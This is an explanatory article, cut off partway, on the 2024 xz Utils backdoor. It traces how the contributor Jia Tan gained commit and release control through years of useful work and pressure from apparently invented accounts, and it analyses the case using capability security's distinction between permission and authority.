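# The 2024 xz Utils Backdoor: How Trust and Contributed Code Gave Authority That No Permission Granted

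## What xz Utils does, and how a permission differs from authority

The xz Utils backdoor was hidden code in xz Utils, a free data-compression package that most Linux systems carry. A contributor using the name Jia Tan added it in February 2024, after more than two years of useful work on the project. On a vulnerable machine, the code would have let its author run any command without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it in late March 2024, after several Linux distributions (packaged versions of Linux, such as Debian and Fedora) had begun to include it in their development releases.

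Nobody had ever given Jia Tan a right over any of those machines. But Lasse Collin, the unpaid programmer who had until then run one small project, had come to share the running of it with Jia Tan. To understand how that nearly gave Jia Tan access to so many servers, we need to distinguish what a person is allowed to do from what they can bring about. Computer scientists had precise terms for this difference long before 2024.

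### The software and the person who ran it

A compression program rewrites a file in fewer bytes, largely by replacing repeated stretches with short references to earlier copies. Another program can later restore the original exactly. The two main parts of xz Utils are xz, a command that a person can type, and liblzma, a library of code that other programs load when they need to compress or decompress something. Once loaded, liblzma runs inside the program with all of that program's rights, including full control of the machine if the program has it.

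According to the project's own figures, in Debian's *README* for xz Utils, typical files come out about 30% smaller than with gzip, the older standard tool. Compressing at the highest settings is slow and can take hundreds of megabytes of memory, but decompressing is fairly quick. The package has its place on Linux machines because this trade-off suits software packages, which a distributor compresses once and many computers then unpack. Debian compresses its packages this way. Ubuntu, Fedora and Arch Linux have moved their packages to a newer method, Zstandard, but still ship xz Utils because a lot of source code comes in .xz files. People also use the format for images of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a cut-down version called XZ Embedded exists for use inside the kernel.

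Collin designed the .xz format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the affair from public mailing lists and code histories. Collin was the project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into it and publishes its releases, and also looked after a Java version. No company was behind this work. In June 2022, Collin answered a complaint about slow progress by reminding the mailing list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project".

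### From a patch to a running server

On 7 February 2022 Collin accepted a patch from Jia Tan that made two functions in liblzma check for missing data. At the time it was the kind of small fix that maintainers welcome, and it would then go through the same steps as any other contributed change.

First, a contributor writes a change and either sends it to the project's mailing list or posts it on the code-hosting site GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or refuse. Anyone may do this, but the contributor decides only what to propose.

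The maintainer then reads the patch and accepts it, reworks it or leaves it out. To accept it, the maintainer records it as a commit in the repository, the public store of the project's code and its history. The repository records the author's name separately from the name of whoever committed the change. A person with commit access has permission to change the official code without asking anyone else.

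A change in the repository still reaches hardly anybody until a maintainer makes a release. The maintainer decides when to do this, gives the version a number and builds a release archive (a "tarball"), which distributions use to build their packages. The archive normally holds files that the repository lacks, because it includes build files that anyone building xz Utils from the repository must first generate with a script. A packager who notices an extra file therefore has no particular reason for alarm. In his report of the backdoor on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2024), Freund wrote that one part of the malicious code was in the published archives but not in the project's repository.

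The maintainer also signs the archive cryptographically. A signature lets others confirm who made the file, but it is not evidence of what the file contains. The two archives containing the backdoor had valid signatures. Collin, posting as Larhzu (2024), confirmed in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan had created and signed them.

The distribution then takes its copy from the original project, xz Utils, which it calls "upstream". For version 5.4.1, which Collin built on 11 January 2023, the download page for Debian's *liblzma5* package still lists the upstream archive (itself an .xz file), its signature, and a separate archive of Debian's own packaging files. Debian's packager, who is not the upstream maintainer, makes the decision at this step. For the later version 5.6.4, Debian names Sebastian Andrzej Siewior as the packager. A new version goes first into Debian's "unstable" collection, then into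 "testing", and finally into a stable release, the kind most servers run.

The administrator of a server comes last, choosing a distribution and installing its updates, often automatically. Programs that use liblzma load the new copy when they next start. On Debian, Fedora and some other distributions, these programs included sshd, which lets people log in over a network, because the distributors had modified sshd in a way that made it load liblzma.

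The people who approve code on its way to users each decide about something different. Collin could look at the changed lines. A packager has a new version of a library, one of thousands of projects in a distribution, and could in principle read every difference from the last version. The administrator sees that updates are available. The person who finally lets the code run has usually never heard of the project or the contributor.

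### Permission and authority

The distinction between permission and authority comes from capability security, a branch of computer science named after the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both points to a thing and lets its holder use it. Mark Miller's work established the distinction in this field, starting with *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003). The paper defines a program's permissions as what it may do to the things it can reach directly, and its authority as every effect it can cause on the things it can reach, whether through its own permissions or through other programs it may interact with.

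Their example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and one file, /etc/passwd, where a Unix system lists its user accounts. Alice has permission to use the file and Bob does not. In the version in *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes any text Bob asks for into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without having permission to use it.

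Bob's authority over the file depends on three facts: Bob can talk to Alice, Alice can write to the file, and Alice does what Bob asks. If any one of them were missing, Bob could do nothing to the file by this route. The first two are permissions, which an auditor could find in the system's records. The third is Alice's behavior, which no list of access rights shows. Her compliance can also be partial. If she began to read Bob's text and refused any line that would create a new account, Bob would keep some authority over the file, but much less.

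A software project fits the same pattern. A permission is a right that someone has granted directly, such as commit access. Authority is everything a party can bring about, including through other people and programs that act on what it says or writes. A contributor without commit access is in Bob's position, with the maintainer as Alice and the repository as the file. The maintainer has no permission to change Debian's packages, but Debian's packager does and generally includes what the maintainer publishes, so the maintainer is in Bob's position with respect to the packager.

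Applying Miller's distinction to xz Utils requires care for two reasons. First, Miller's "subjects" are units of computation, and people are less predictable, though the dissertation later applies the same thinking to people in an organisation. Second, Alice and Bob cooperate knowingly in the textbook case, whereas none of the people who passed xz Utils along to servers agreed to help install a backdoor. But Miller derives Bob's authority from the permissions in place and what Alice does, regardless of her reasons. On that reading, Alice extends Bob's authority just as far when he has fooled her as when she helps him willingly.

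It is much harder to measure authority than to list permissions. Suppose the question is whether Bob could ever affect some third party, Carol. Checking the current permissions is trivial, and Miller calls the result unsafe, because it can miss an indirect route. Working out Bob's eventual authority exactly is intractable, since one would have to predict the behaviour of every program in between. What remains is to look for an upper bound, a set that certainly contains Bob's real authority and perhaps more besides. Miller gives two, which nest like this:

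eventual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

The topology-based bound uses only the map of who can reach whom, and assumes that everyone might pass along anything. It never classes a dangerous arrangement as safe, but it classes many harmless ones as dangerous. Applied to open-source software, it would treat every stranger with an email account as having authority over every Linux server, because code sent to a mailing list can end up on a server. The behaviour-based bound is tighter because it includes assumptions that particular participants will refuse particular things, so it can class as safe some arrangements that the topology-based bound rejects. One such assumption is that a maintainer will review contributions and refuse harmful ones, and most of people's confidence in open-source software depends on it. It fails when the reviewer misses something, or when the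 contributor becomes the reviewer.

Miller first gave these definitions informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal versions for a small programming language. Maintainers and packagers have to rely on the informal ones.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that this could mean the least permission or the least authority, and they see an enormous difference between the two.

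The Unix commands cp and cat can both copy a file, but they need different access. The cp command receives two file names and looks them up itself, so it needs the right to open any file that its user could open. With cat, the user's shell can open the two files beforehand and hand over just those, so cat could do the work with no access to anything else. (On today's systems it runs with all of its user's rights anyway.) A compression library, like cat, needs little more than some bytes to read and somewhere to put the result, but on an ordinary Linux system it gets whatever access the program around it has.

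The two readings of least privilege set different requirements for a maintainer adding a helper to a project like Collin's. If it means least permission, a maintainer who grants commit access to only one repository has been careful. If it means least authority, the maintainer would also have to consider where that repository's code will run.

### The episode in outline

Jia Tan began sending useful patches to xz Utils in October 2021. In the spring of 2022, accounts that were probably invented, including "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", began pressing Collin to hand the project to someone new. Jia Tan had commit access by the end of 2022 and built a first release, version 5.4.2, on 18 March 2023. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the repository, disguised as test files. A day later, Jia Tan published the archive for version 5.6.0 with an altered build script that inserted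 the hidden code into liblzma when a distribution built its package. Debian's unstable and testing collections and Fedora's development versions included the new release, while Jia Tan and at least one other suspect account urged distributions to adopt it or its successor, 5.6.1. Freund, who had been investigating slow logins and odd memory errors on a Debian system, published a warning on 29 March 2024, and the distributions returned to older versions before the backdoor had reached many machines in everyday use.

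## How useful patches led to commit access and control of releases

Jia Tan wrote about one in six commits in the history of xz Utils. Eight were malicious, all from 2024. The rest provided tests, documentation, bug fixes and regular releases. This useful work led Collin to gradually give Jia Tan the permissions that the attack needed.

### The libarchive change of November 2021

*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025), a study of contribution data, notes that the GitHub account JiaT75 dates from January 2021. The account first contributed to projects other than xz, including libarchive, a library that many systems use to read and write archive formats such as tar and zip. In November 2021 Jia Tan changed libarchive's tar command so that, when it failed to unpack a file, it would print the reason beside the file's name.

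The new lines printed that reason with fprintf, the ordinary C function, although the code just above printed the file's name with libarchive's own safe_fprintf. Terminals treat some character sequences as commands, for example to move the cursor or erase a line. Libarchive's function makes these sequences harmless, but fprintf passes them through, so someone who could get hostile text into an error message could alter what the user saw. According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), no one noticed at the time.

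Developers revisited Jia Tan's change to libarchive as soon as Freund had published his warning. Ed Maste, a FreeBSD developer, wrote a fix of a few lines. Maste's *tar* (2024), the version that FreeBSD adopted on 31 March, replaces fprintf with safe_fprintf and reports the correct error number, which Jia Tan's version could get wrong. Debian's copy of the fix, Maste's *robust-error-reporting.patch* (2024), is dated 30 March and belongs to the libarchive package in what was then Debian's stable release. A weakness that Jia Tan introduced had therefore already reached ordinary machines through libarchive, independently of xz. The Guix distribution also adopted the fix. A developer called the flaw a "potential vulnerability" in Guix's *Xz backdoor / JiaT75 cleanup for libarchive*, which links to libarchive's own discussion of the account's activity.

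Nobody has shown that Jia Tan introduced the flaw in the November 2021 commit on purpose. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) classes the commit as the account's first suspicious one but leaves open whether it is connected to the xz attack. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) records a meeting where industry security staff said that intent is very hard to judge from a single commit, because a harmful change can look like an honest mistake. They suggested that a reviewer might also need to consider the contributor's history. Jia Tan had almost no history in November 2021, but two years later had a long one, nearly all of it reassuring.

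### First patches to xz Utils

Jia Tan's first patch to xz Utils, on 29 October 2021, added an .editorconfig file, which tells text editors how to indent the code. A maintainer can accept a patch like this without much thought, since it cannot break the program. Writing one requires no knowledge of compression.

Two weeks later Jia Tan first reviewed a code change. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), the most detailed study of the contribution record, judges that Jia Tan reviewed code reasonably well even when it was fairly complicated. Competent reviews probably help a maintainer working mostly alone more than additional patches do, because they reduce the amount the maintainer has to read instead of adding to it.

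On 29 November Jia Tan sent a fix for a problem with reproducible builds. A build is reproducible when two people who compile the same source get identical files, which lets outsiders check that nobody has tampered with the result. The missing-data checks followed in February 2022. By 22 April, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Collin had put four of Jia Tan's patches into the repository, each with a line of thanks. Cox found nothing wrong with the early patches even in retrospect.

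The patches quickly raised Jia Tan's standing. On 19 May 2022 Collin told the mailing list that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role later. He added that his own resources were too limited and that something had to change in the long term. On 10 June he merged Jia Tan's tests for the liblzma functions that report a machine's memory and number of processors. By 29 June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The suspect accounts were pressing him during these weeks, but he had already mentioned the bigger role in reply to a fairly mild question about the Java version.

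Collin conceded in June that not much had happened in the repository yet. His opinion rested largely on private contact, most of which is unavailable to researchers. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* places Jia Tan on the project's chat channel, and Collin's later notes mention feedback he gave in a chat. Przymus and Durieux had neither the private conversations nor the channel's complete history, so the public record probably understates how much help Collin was getting.

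The project did become more active. Przymus and Durieux counted 65 commits with a message of thanks in the period after Collin first accepted Jia Tan's work. In earlier years the median had been 16 and the highest 49. On 27 September 2022 Jia Tan posted a summary of the work remaining before version 5.4.0, which was to add a decompressor that could use several processor cores at once. The maintainer normally sets out the release plan, but Jia Tan was doing so a month before receiving any formal permission.

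### Work as a co-maintainer

After the backdoor was discovered, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits from December 2022 onward again and published his notes on the website of Tukaani, the name under which he releases his compression software. Collin is not a neutral judge of his own project, but his notes are specific and include his irritations, and anyone can compare them with the public code. A large share of the entries are just the word "OK".

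Much of the work at the start of 2023 was tests and documentation. Collin thought one of the first tests was a fine start and fixed a memory leak in another. While reviewing a third, he found a bug in liblzma itself. Jia Tan spent much of February improving the descriptions that programmers rely on when using liblzma's functions, and corrected some wrong statements about which errors a function could return.

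Collin, the project's founder, gave in to Jia Tan in two disagreements. Jia Tan first wanted the tests to use liblzma's internal definitions, and later wanted additions to the library's public interface that Collin still considers useless. Neither change did any harm, but by early 2023 Jia Tan could evidently win an argument with Collin by persisting.

Some of the work had ordinary faults. In January 2023 Jia Tan reorganised the code that handles file-name endings, and the change waited on a side branch until Collin allowed the merge. It introduced a bug that could make xz refuse to compress data in a format without the usual headers unless the user named a file ending, even when none was needed. Collin noticed the bug in November. The first fix was slightly wrong, and Jia Tan put the work off to another day, then finished it and added a test script to keep the bug from returning. The release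 notes for version 5.4.6 (XZ Utils, 2024) list the fix among several other small ones.

Jia Tan also took on larger work. In the summer of 2023, Jia Tan made a series of commits that let users define up to nine extra sets of compression settings for different parts of a file. Collin found the code more complicated than necessary and rewrote much of it in May 2024. Jia Tan also added an integer overflow check to the part of liblzma that indexes a file's contents. Collin thought a proper fix was worthwhile, although the bug could do little harm in practice.

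Jia Tan's hardest contribution was a faster decoder, written at Collin's request in April 2023 and added to the repository in February 2024. A decoder must not read past the end of its input. The old code checked for this each time it needed a byte, while the new code checked once per pass through its main loop, making sure enough bytes remained for the worst case. Jia Tan had set this minimum at 20 bytes. Collin worked out that the worst case, including a last step after the marker that ends the data, needed 21, and corrected the number before committing the code in Jia Tan's name.

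In the month when Jia Tan added the backdoor, Collin was still reading Jia Tan's code closely enough to catch a one-byte error. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in test files and a release archive, where this kind of reading would not easily find it.

### The amount and kind of work

Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing list messages. They labelled the messages, reviews and discussions by hand, without fixed categories, because there was no established scheme for this kind of attack. A program sorted the 91,263 changed lines into code, tests, documentation and translations.

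They divide the affair into five phases, each beginning with a new kind of activity or with a commit that the attack needed:

| Phase | Begins | What marks the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2021 | Jia Tan's first proposed patch |
| 2 | February 2022 | Collin's first acceptance of Jia Tan's work |
| 3 | December 2022 | The project's move to GitHub |
| 4 | June 2023 | The ifunc patches, which later gave the backdoor its foothold |
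| 5 | January 2024 | The first commit of the backdoor |

Jia Tan mostly wrote code in 2022, did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, and went back to code in early 2024. Over the whole period, Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than source code. Przymus and Durieux see this as a way to build credibility with less involvement and less scrutiny. They also found that Jia Tan used a grammar checker and worked through a build tool's warnings, which would have produced a steady supply of small things to fix. By 2023 Jia Tan was also writing the announcements and answering most of the questions on GitHub.

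The translation figures may overstate how much Jia Tan wrote. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan replaced the usual process with machine translation or text copied from other projects, because the work covered so many languages. Collin separately compared the translation files with those of the Translation Project, a volunteer group that translates free software, and found them sound. He could explain the differences, which were often only in spacing. If he is right, many of the translated lines under Jia Tan's name were probably other people's work that a maintainer had copied in, as maintainers routinely do.

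Counts of Jia Tan's commits agree fairly well. Nealon found from the repository that Jia Tan had written 17.38% of its 2,854 commits, or about 496. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, put Jia Tan's output at over 500 patches across several GitHub projects. A student blog at the University of Calgary cited GitHub's contributor graph, which showed 404 commits by Jia Tan from 2023 on and 283 by Collin. The blog gets other facts wrong, but its figure for Jia Tan is compatible with Nealon's if Jia Tan wrote roughly 90 commits in 2022.

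Welsh and colleagues also counted changes to individual files between January 2022 and June 2024. Collin made 1,973 and Jia Tan 697, but Jia Tan's changes averaged about 132 lines and Collin's about 47, so each added or deleted about 92,000 lines in total. Collin's total includes the cleanup after the attack. The standard deviation of Jia Tan's changes was 492 lines, so a few very large changes must account for much of Jia Tan's total, and the average is a poor guide to a typical change.

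Accounts of the affair name different "first" commits by Jia Tan, partly because Git stores both the date someone wrote a commit and the date someone added it to the repository. Nealon found that Jia Tan wrote one commit in late January 2022 that was not added until July. It was written before the missing-data checks but accepted after them.

### The permissions, and why Collin granted them

| Date | Permission | Who granted it | What it allowed |
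|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the Tukaani organisation on GitHub | Probably Collin | Nothing by itself, but commit access required it |
| 30 November 2022 | A share in the project's bug-report address | Collin | Receiving bug reports, with a listing as one of two maintainers |
| By 30 December 2022 | Commit access | Collin | Changing the official code without asking |
| 18 March 2023 | Signing a release (5.4.2); building the archives from 5.4.3 on | Collin | Deciding what packagers received |
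| 20 March 2023 | Contact for oss-fuzz | Google, which runs the service | Receiving the results of automated bug-testing |
| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's website | Collin | Editing the pages at one web address |
| 20 March 2024 | Listing as a maintainer of the Linux kernel's xz code | Collin proposed it to the kernel developers | A recognised role in the kernel, if they agreed |

Everything in the table concerns maintaining a compression project. When Collin granted it, he had no particular reason to think about sshd or other people's servers.

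The move to GitHub made sense for a project that wanted more help. Przymus and Durieux found 17 people active there in the months after the move, 13 of whom had long histories and accounts created before 2021. They write that Jia Tan created both the organisation and the repository on 12 December 2022, and so owned them from the start. This does not fit well with the dates in two other sources. RepositoryStats' *tukaani-project / xz* dates the repository's creation to 18 October, and Cox writes that Jia Tan joined the organisation ten days later. The project may have only begun to use the repository in earnest in December.

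Collin dealt with his most visible problem, the unanswered mail, by sharing the bug-report address with Jia Tan. He gave up little control, because the address was on his own domain and forwarded messages to both of them. On 30 March 2024, according to his statement as Larhzu, he stopped it from forwarding anything to Jia Tan. Jia Tan went further without asking for a new permission, and replaced Collin's address with a personal one as the contact when setting up the form GitHub users fill in to report problems.

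Commit access came after more than a year of patches and at least six months of regular private collaboration. On 30 December 2022 Jia Tan merged a batch of commits directly, which showed Cox that Jia Tan had commit access by then. The access may have seemed a modest risk, since every commit stays in the public history and Collin could undo any of them. The two also kept some informal rules. For example, the file-ending change waited for Collin's approval. Jia Tan used the access to put the hidden files into the repository, but did not rewrite the project's history. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan does not appear to have exploited this permission in the attack, which is hard to reconcile with their own count of eight malicious commits.

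Collin handed over releases in stages. For version 5.4.1, in January 2023, Collin set the version number and Jia Tan wrote the release notes (XZ Utils, 2023). For 5.4.2, in March, Jia Tan signed the tag, which marks one state of the code as a release. Cox credits Jia Tan with building that release as well, but according to Collin's notes, which are more exact, Collin built and signed the archives himself. Jia Tan first built archives for 5.4.3 and for 5.2.12, an update to an older series. By 5.4.5, in the autumn, Jia Tan was setting the version number and writing the notes (XZ Utils, 2023).

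Even then, Collin checked the releases. One of the 5.4.4 archives was too large because Jia Tan had compressed it at the default level. Collin pointed this out, and Jia Tan replaced it. In 5.4.5, the archive recorded the wrong owners and permissions for its files. Jia Tan had probably typed a standard build command instead of the project's own variant, but would not admit to such a simple mistake, and Collin kept asking. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found no other difference, and let the release go ahead.

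That comparison checked the step that Jia Tan would later abuse. Collin made it because something harmless looked odd, and he found nothing wrong. In 2024 he re-examined the archives of all five versions that Jia Tan had released before 5.6.0, and they were clean. The last, 5.4.6, came out on 26 January 2024, four weeks before the backdoored 5.6.0.

The oss-fuzz change also looked like routine upkeep. The service runs programs on huge numbers of malformed inputs and reports crashes to a contact, who should have time to act on them. In March 2023 that person was Jia Tan. As the contact, Jia Tan would also be among the first to hear if the automated tests found problems in later changes.

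An issue opened by an account with little history prompted Collin to move the project's web pages to GitHub. The code was already there, and the move made the pages easier to edit. Collin appears to have pointed one subdomain at GitHub's servers, and Jia Tan controlled only the pages there. Collin alone had access to the main Tukaani site and to the older copy of the repositories on his own server. After the backdoor was discovered, he deleted the subdomain and moved the project's pages back.

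The kernel listing was only a proposal, which Collin sent to the kernel's developers on 20 March 2024, nine days before Freund published his warning. His patches replaced his personal address with the names of both maintainers. Cox sees no sign of bad faith on Collin's part. The project had two maintainers by then and the kernel's records named only one, so Collin was correcting an outdated entry.

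### The same record from an honest contributor

Przymus and Durieux conclude that a record like Jia Tan's is very hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic, capable volunteer. They identify a few oddities: Jia Tan's apparent expertise changed quickly, the hours seem out of proportion to the project, and Jia Tan took part in every kind of work on it. They acknowledge that hindsight may have biased them, since they already knew what Jia Tan had done. But good new maintainers are like this too. A maintainer who treats them with suspicion is likely to lose them, and Collin had no one else to take over.

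Nealon's study comes closest to a direct test. It compares xz Utils with 19 other projects that the service manager systemd uses in some way, and asks whether Jia Tan's behavior stands out. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had at some point merged one of their own with no review by anyone else. Nealon then kept only those who had first done so within two years of their first commit, and removed people with older histories in the project and cases where the dates made no sense. Four people remained:

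| Person | Time from first commit to first unreviewed merge | Unreviewed merges |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor A | 2 months | 43 |
| Contributor B | 7 months | 7 |
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 24 |
| Contributor C | 20 months | 3 |

Nealon found innocent explanations for the other three. Contributor A, who had moved five times as fast as Jia Tan, had become the project's principal maintainer after meeting their predecessor in person. A second search was for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits but had been present for less than 20% of its history. It again returned four names: Jia Tan, Contributor A, and two established maintainers of other projects.

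Nealon regards both searches as useful signals because they cut about two thousand people down to a handful. That seems fair for deciding whom to look at first. But Nealon designed the filters around a known attacker, and three of the four people in each list were still honest. A maintainer in Collin's position would have had even less use for them, since he already knew that Jia Tan was new and busy, and had himself arranged for Jia Tan to merge code alone.

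Welsh and colleagues are more hopeful about combining signals. They point to the size of Jia Tan's changes, commits at unusual hours, and differences in writing style that might mean two people shared the account. Each signal is weak on its own. They note that harmless code also arrived at odd hours, and Collin gives ordinary explanations for some of the strange timestamps, such as one person committing work in the other's name by agreement. The style evidence comes from a method that sorts texts into as many groups as the researcher chooses. Two groups gave the cleanest split, but one person writing in different moods could also produce that result.

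In Nealon's comparison, the honest contributors were cleared mostly by information about who they were: a meeting in person, an employer's staff page, or an email address at a known company. Nealon warns against treating the lack of such information as evidence of guilt, because many legitimate contributors work under an alias and leave few other traces online.

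## How invented users pressed the maintainer, and what is known about them

"Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" left even fewer traces than Jia Tan and are known only from emails to xz-devel, the project's mailing list. Between 22 April and 22 June 2022 they sent the list at least seven messages about slow progress, and by the end both were urging Collin to hand over part of his work. Anyone may write to a public mailing list, so they needed no permission, and any influence they had over xz Utils depended on how Collin reacted.

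### The emails of April to June 2022

Jia Tan sent a patch to the list on 19 April 2022, and three days later Kumar complained that it had not been accepted. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* gives dates and extracts for this message and six more:

| Date | Sender | Message | Means of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Kumar | Patches wait for years here, and this one will be no quicker | Complaint about delay |
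| 19 May | Ens | Is the Java version still maintained? | Polite question about neglected work |
| 27 May | Kumar | The patch is over a month old and no nearer acceptance | Complaint about delay, now sarcastic |
| 7 June | Kumar | Nothing will move without a new maintainer, because the present one no longer cares | Accusation of indifference, and a first call for a replacement |
| 14 June | Kumar | Collin is choking the project, so why wait to change maintainer? | Appeal to the project's needs |
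| 21 June | Ens | Sorry about your health, but know your limits and pass something on | Sympathy turned into an argument for stepping aside |
| 22 June | Kumar | Why can't Jia Tan commit the patch? | Request that Jia Tan have commit access |

The first complaint was unreasonable, because three days is a short wait on a volunteer project and Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Kumar also called the patch a "quality of life feature". Kumar was therefore recommending Jia Tan's work while blaming Collin for delaying it.

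Ens's question about the Java version was much milder. Collin replied the same day, apologized for being slow, and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role later.

On 7 June Kumar joined that conversation, but wrote to Ens instead of Collin. Kumar advised Ens to wait for a new maintainer or start a separate copy of the project, since the current maintainer had "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin now saw one apparent stranger blaming him to another. An accusation like that is hard to ignore, and he could hardly answer it without explaining himself.

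He did so the next day, writing that he had not lost interest but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues. He said he had been working a little with Jia Tan in private, and that perhaps Jia Tan would have a bigger role. He also reminded the list that nobody was paying him. His illness and the lack of pay were both good reasons for others to be patient.

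In a message of 14 June, Kumar ignored both and complained that the only progress since April had been small changes to test code. Some of those changes were Jia Tan's own work, which Collin had merged four days earlier. Kumar then asked why Collin should wait for version 5.4.0 before changing maintainer, as if the change were already settled. Kumar also doubted that 5.4.0 would appear that year, but it came out in December.

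A week later Ens did respond to Collin's reasons. Ens was sorry about his mental health, but thought it "important to be aware of your own limits". Ens accepted that xz was a hobby project, "but the community desires more", and suggested that Collin pass on the C version and look after the Java one, or do the reverse. Collin had mentioned his illness to explain why things were slow, and thirteen days later Ens used it as a reason for him to give up one of the versions. The "community" seems to have been small, since Przymus and Durieux count two new users who pressed Collin in this period.

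On 22 June Kumar mentioned Jia Tan's recent commits and asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" Jia Tan did not yet have commit access, and Kumar's question raised the matter without Jia Tan having to. In the messages that Cox quotes, neither Kumar nor Ens asks for a role in the project.

Collin replied on 29 June that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already and that a change in maintainership was in progress. He also wrote that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer or passing the projects on completely. He had found this difficult because the person would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in this particular software. Thorned_Rose, a forum user who runs a charity almost alone, later quoted Collin on this and recognised the problem, since many people offer to help and then find they have no time.

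### What the emails changed

Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, and he says the pressure worked. The dates support only a weaker conclusion.

Collin wrote about Jia Tan's future three times. On 19 May he wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role. On 8 June, after Kumar had accused him of not caring, he wrote that "perhaps" this would happen and "we'll see", which was if anything more hesitant. His wording became much firmer only on 29 June. By then he had received three more emails from Kumar and Ens, but he had also merged two more of Jia Tan's commits, so he may have been responding to the work as much as to the pressure.

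Collin made the 19 May remark before anyone had called for a new maintainer. The campaign had some influence on it, since Kumar had already complained once and Collin was answering Ens. But he was describing help that Jia Tan had already given him in private, and by his own account he had long wanted a co-maintainer. Kumar and Ens therefore did not give him the idea of sharing the work, and they probably did not lead him to choose Jia Tan either.

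The complaints did get Collin to explain himself in public. He replied on 8 June that he was unwell, and on 29 June that the project's maintainership was changing. Announcing the change may have made it harder for him to put off. But after two months of complaints, he had still not accepted the patch that Kumar's messages were ostensibly about.

Jia Tan joined the GitHub organisation and then gained commit access four to six months after the last of these emails, and Cox lists no further pressure during that time. If Kumar and Ens had never written, Collin would probably still have wanted help, and Jia Tan would still have been the obvious person to provide it. The emails could plausibly have hurried Collin or made a friendly, competent helper more welcome by contrast, but the public messages cannot show how much difference either effect made.

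### The evidence that Kumar and Ens were invented

Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime, noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in stolen data. Cox considers this a strong sign that they were fake. People who use an address for years tend to register with many services, some of which eventually have their customer records stolen, so an address missing from all such data is probably new or hardly used. Cox also points to the common pattern of a name followed by digits. More addresses of this kind appeared in March 2024, when unknown accounts asked Debian to adopt the backdoored release.

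The two accounts' behaviour also suggests a campaign. Kumar turned Ens's complaint about Java into a case for replacing Collin, and Ens later made the same case more gently. Welsh and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that are negative in tone, favour one contributor and have little to do with the code itself. Kumar fits this description well, but the two accounts wrote so few messages that Welsh and colleagues had little to analyse.

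Przymus and Durieux searched most thoroughly for a connection between the accounts. They tested statistically whether several were working together, and compared 62 email addresses with Have I Been Pwned, a service that records which addresses have appeared in data breaches. They conclude that someone probably created the extra personas to add credibility and pressure, but they found no direct links between the accounts. Their list of the ways Jia Tan gained a position in the project still includes calling for more maintainers in 2022. That assumes Jia Tan was behind Kumar and Ens, which is probably right, but their analysis did not establish it.

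Their figures also show why a short-lived account is weak evidence that a user was invented. Eight new people wrote to the mailing list between February and December 2022, joining 29 earlier participants, and six of the eight were active only in that period. Most of the newcomers were not pressing Collin. People often write to a small project when they have a problem and leave once they have an answer. Some keep a separate address for public lists to avoid spam, and that address might never appear in a data breach.

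Cox writes that the addresses did not appear on xz-devel again, but someone using the name Dennis Ens was writing to Collin about the Java version in March 2024. Ens had compressed a file of about 1.2 gigabytes with both versions, which took seventeen and a half minutes in Java and about seven in C. Ens asked whether the Java version could be made faster, why the two compressed files differed in size, and when the next release would come. Collin answered each question in detail and hoped to have the release ready in a month or two.

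A real user of the Java version might well send an email like this two years after first asking about it. But Ens sent it on 5 March, ten days after Jia Tan had published the first backdoored release, when it would have suited an attacker for Collin to be busy with Java. Kumar was very probably invented, since he complained after only three days and took an interest in Jia Tan's commit access. The case against Ens is weaker and depends more on Ens's association with other suspect accounts.

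### The names behind Jia Tan

Jia Tan's name and email address vary between commits. Most commits use jiat0218@gmail.com, but one that Collin merged on 14 June 2022 uses jiat75@gmail.com. Cox suggests that Jia Tan had briefly set up Git wrongly and forgotten which invented address to use. One commit from December 2022 gives a longer name, "Jia Cheong Tan".

Some readers thought that this longer name mixed two systems for writing Chinese in Roman letters, and concluded that a foreigner had put it together from plausible parts. But a Chinese operator might choose an unconvincing name to give that impression, and a random name generator could also produce one. Richard W.M. Jones, a Red Hat developer, doubted the names on the day Freund published his warning. In a message that Jerry James quoted on a Fedora mailing list, Jones put "Jia Tan" in quotation marks because it was almost certainly not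 a real person's name, and did the same for "Hans Jansen", an account that had supplied code the backdoor later relied on.

### The time zones

Git records the time and time zone of each commit from the contributor's own computer. In April 2024, several programmers on the Openwall list where Freund had reported the backdoor used these records to work out where Jia Tan might live.

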